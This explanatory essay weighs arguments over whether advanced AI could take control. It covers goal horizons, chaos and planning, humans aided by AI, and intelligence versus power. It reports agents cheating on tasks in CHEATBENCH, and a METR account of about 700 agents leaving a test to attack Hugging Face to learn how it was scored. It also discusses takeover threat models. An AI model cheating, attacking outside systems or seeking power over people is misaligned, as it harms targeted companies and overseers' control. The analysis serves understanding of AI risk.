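People decide which tools to give an agent, and they can limit the damage any user of a system can do. The United States, for example, has spent decades building safeguards against unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Sotos points out that even a brilliant machine with a perfect plan might have to wait for equipment that does not exist yet, and that people could stop it in the meantime. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critical review of the argument that AI threatens human existence, Grace (2022) adds that people's power depends on what society lets them do, such as own property, vote or hold a job. People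 could deny machines all of these rights and opportunities.

However, people often connect systems for convenience and do not always protect them well. Sotos notes that food, water and energy supplies depend on the internet and lack safeguards like those for nuclear weapons.

Agents also do not always stay within the limits people set. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CHEATBENCH* that all nine AI agents tested sometimes cheated on tasks that called for honest work, with overall scores from 11 to 78 per cent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents went outside a test and attacked the company Hugging Face in July, apparently to learn how the test was scored. It also reports that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

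### Whether training to win creates wider aims

These agents broke rules to get a better result on a test. That is different from wanting something unrelated to the test, such as power over people.

Barak and Edelman say that a system has a goal if, in hindsight, the simplest explanation of its actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal. They call winning a chess game and designing a bridge short-term goals, because someone can judge the result on its own merits. Making a company as valuable as possible over ten years is a long-term goal.

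Barak and Edelman argue that training a system for short-term results gives it no reason to develop long-term goals. Their example is a program that learns to write software and earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. If it later writes the tests as well, it could deliberately write a faulty one, accept a low reward now, and collect high rewards on every later task. They think it would not, because training made it maximise the reward for each task separately.

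Grace makes the same point with chess. A player who cares most about winning the timed game she is playing should not spend her time gathering resources to improve her play. Grace also doubts that long-term goals would usually make a takeover worthwhile. She writes that ruling the universe would help her find romance, but that getting there would take an absurd amount of effort for that purpose. The same might be true for a machine, unless taking over was far easier for it than for her.

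Training a system directly for distant goals is also difficult. In *reinforcement learning*, a reward strengthens the actions that led to it, so a system has to reach the reward before it can learn anything. If every step carries a 1 per cent risk of a dead end, a system gets through 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100), and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. AlphaZero could start another game whenever it lost, but a system acting in the world can't reset it after a failure. Developers can make the problem easier by rewarding progress along the way.

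The Hugging Face attack is consistent with the claim that short-term training produces short-term goals, since the agents' apparent aim was still to do well on a test. But it shows that short-term goals offer less protection than Barak and Edelman suggested, because an agent with no goal beyond its current task may still attack another company if that looks useful for the task. Some agents also put their own results at risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they maximise reward on each task separately.

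Nobody has publicly established why the agents behaved this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. If they did, the same training methods could produce it in later systems, even if developers don't intend it.

### Planning in an unpredictable world

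Chess rewards planning because only the players' moves change the board. Planning is harder in much of the world. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, discusses chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. The weather is the classic example. Detailed simulations predict it well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on local climate records.

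Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. A forecaster who measures the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely gains about ten days, because 2^10 is 1,024. Gaining another ten days would take measurements a million times more precise than the original. The same would be true for a superintelligence, and it could never remove the uncertainty completely, because quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure.

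Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, since a manipulator needs to predict how they will react. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole behaves chaotically. Persuasion can also shift average opinion without exact predictions of what any particular person will do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI shifted average opinion by about 13 points.

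Barak and Edelman conclude that superior intelligence helps less and less as the horizon gets longer. They compare two ways for AI to help run a company. In one, an AI adviser proposes decisions to a human chief executive and explains each one in terms of something measurable, such as market share. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a strategy that it cannot explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through an enormous number of variations. They see little evidence that an AI chief executive would help much, because the real world is too unpredictable for such elaborate plans.

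They also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues compared across occupations.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
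| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Heads of large companies score lower than doctors on cognitive tests but earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

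The data support a weaker conclusion. Doctors also fall far short of three standard deviations, so the same reasoning would imply that processing information is not the key to medicine either. Chief executives of larger companies score higher, which suggests that the ability matters. The table also covers only people, and a machine might be far outside their range.

Grace anticipates this last objection and answers that the human range is already wide. By her rough figures, about 2,000 rating points separate the best chess players from the worst, and between 400 and 2,800 separate an amateur from a player who moves at random. She thinks that if intelligence decided who has power, the differences between people should be large enough for us to see it. But chess engines are rated hundreds of points above the best human player, and we can't tell from the Swedish data how much a comparable lead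 would help in politics or business.

Unpredictability also matters less to an agent that can change its plans. A driver cannot predict the traffic ten minutes ahead but still gets home by reacting to it. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI system would need to find only one plan that gave it a significant advantage, whereas they would have to show that no such plan exists.

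Tests that measure how long a task AI agents can complete, in hours of a skilled person's work, only partly address Barak and Edelman's doubt. An agent that can finish several days' work does far more than choose a chess move, but Barak and Edelman could still call the task short-term because somebody can check the result at the end. The plans they have in mind last for years and involve many people with plans of their own. Success on tasks that take days is weak evidence that an agent could carry out such plans.

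Forecasting is a more direct test, though the evidence so far is partly anecdotal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes people who say their AI forecasting systems make large profits, including one who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 per cent. The blog's author believes them but concedes that the 25 per cent result could be luck. If the claims hold up, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about forecasting, but Heninger and Johnson could still be right, since a system that predicts elections better than anyone may be useless for predicting next month's weather.

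### People with AI systems of their own

People defending themselves against a hostile machine could get help, unlike Carlsen in a chess game. Barak and Edelman therefore think that loss of control requires two hypotheses to be true. The first is that a powerful AI system with long-term goals exists, and the second is that in several key domains, *only* systems with long-term goals are powerful. They grant the first for the sake of argument and doubt the second. If systems with short-term goals are nearly as capable, people can use them to write secure software and to monitor other AI systems.

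Chess no longer seems to support this view. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But they know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner had nothing left to add.

A person with no skill at chess can match Stockfish if she has an equally good copy of it and plays the moves it chooses. This works because her copy is strong and does what she asks. Barak and Edelman's argument depends on the same two conditions. People's AI systems will not help them much against a hostile one if those systems are much weaker than it or cannot be trusted to oppose it.

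Grace thinks a person with tools may be slower than an agent with the same abilities built in, much as someone who needs a calculator is slower than someone who can multiply in her head. The delay hardly matters for one large decision but matters a lot when the situation changes quickly. This fits the persuasion experiments, where speed accounted for AI's lead. The debaters had trained with AI but competed without it, so the experiments don't show how well they would have done with its help during the conversation.

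### Authority and trust

A machine could have all the abilities described so far and still hold no office and have no money or allies. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many domains, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Intelligence could instead mean skill with abstract ideas, but the most powerful people are not the most skilled at that. Patel blames games such as Go for the confusion between intelligence and power, because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning.

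Grace also cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. She notes that building the atomic bomb took 100,000 people several years, even with help from the mathematician John von Neumann. She adds that machines would have a disadvantage as employees, because people cannot easily check an AI system's values and may prefer someone they trust.

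These facts show that intelligence is not sufficient for power, but not that it is unimportant. A reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Another, replying to a copy of the essay on a discussion forum, imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI system working towards the same goals. Unlike von Neumann, a program can be in 1,000 places at once, so comparing one machine with one genius may understate what the program could do.

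Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means. People might then lose the ability to correct these companies gradually, even if no single machine outwits them.

Grace answers such arguments by pointing to existing corporations. They can do far more than any individual, they pursue goals that differ from most people's, and people still keep them more or less in check. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why. One possible reason is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to take part.

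People might also give a machine authority. In 2022 Grace imagined AI systems that had no property or votes but spoke so persuasively that people might willingly hand them power. Hackenburg and colleagues' results make that possibility harder to dismiss.

The table applies the five premises to three kinds of system. Its last column may soon be out of date, because AI systems improved quickly at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

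| Premise | Stockfish | Language model without tools | AI agent with tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at skills that bear on control | No | Yes for persuasion by text | Yes for persuasion by text; groups of agents can also hack a company |
| Lasting effects outside the game | None | Only if people act on its words | Yes, directly |
| Aims that conflict with those of the people in charge | No | Unclear | Some agents break rules to succeed at a task; little evidence of aims beyond the task |
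| An advantage in planning over months or years | No, it plans only within a game | Untested; it can propose a plan but needs people to carry it out | Untested; agents have kept up joint projects for days |
| A lead over people who have AI, money and authority | No, its owner can close the app | Not shown | Not shown |
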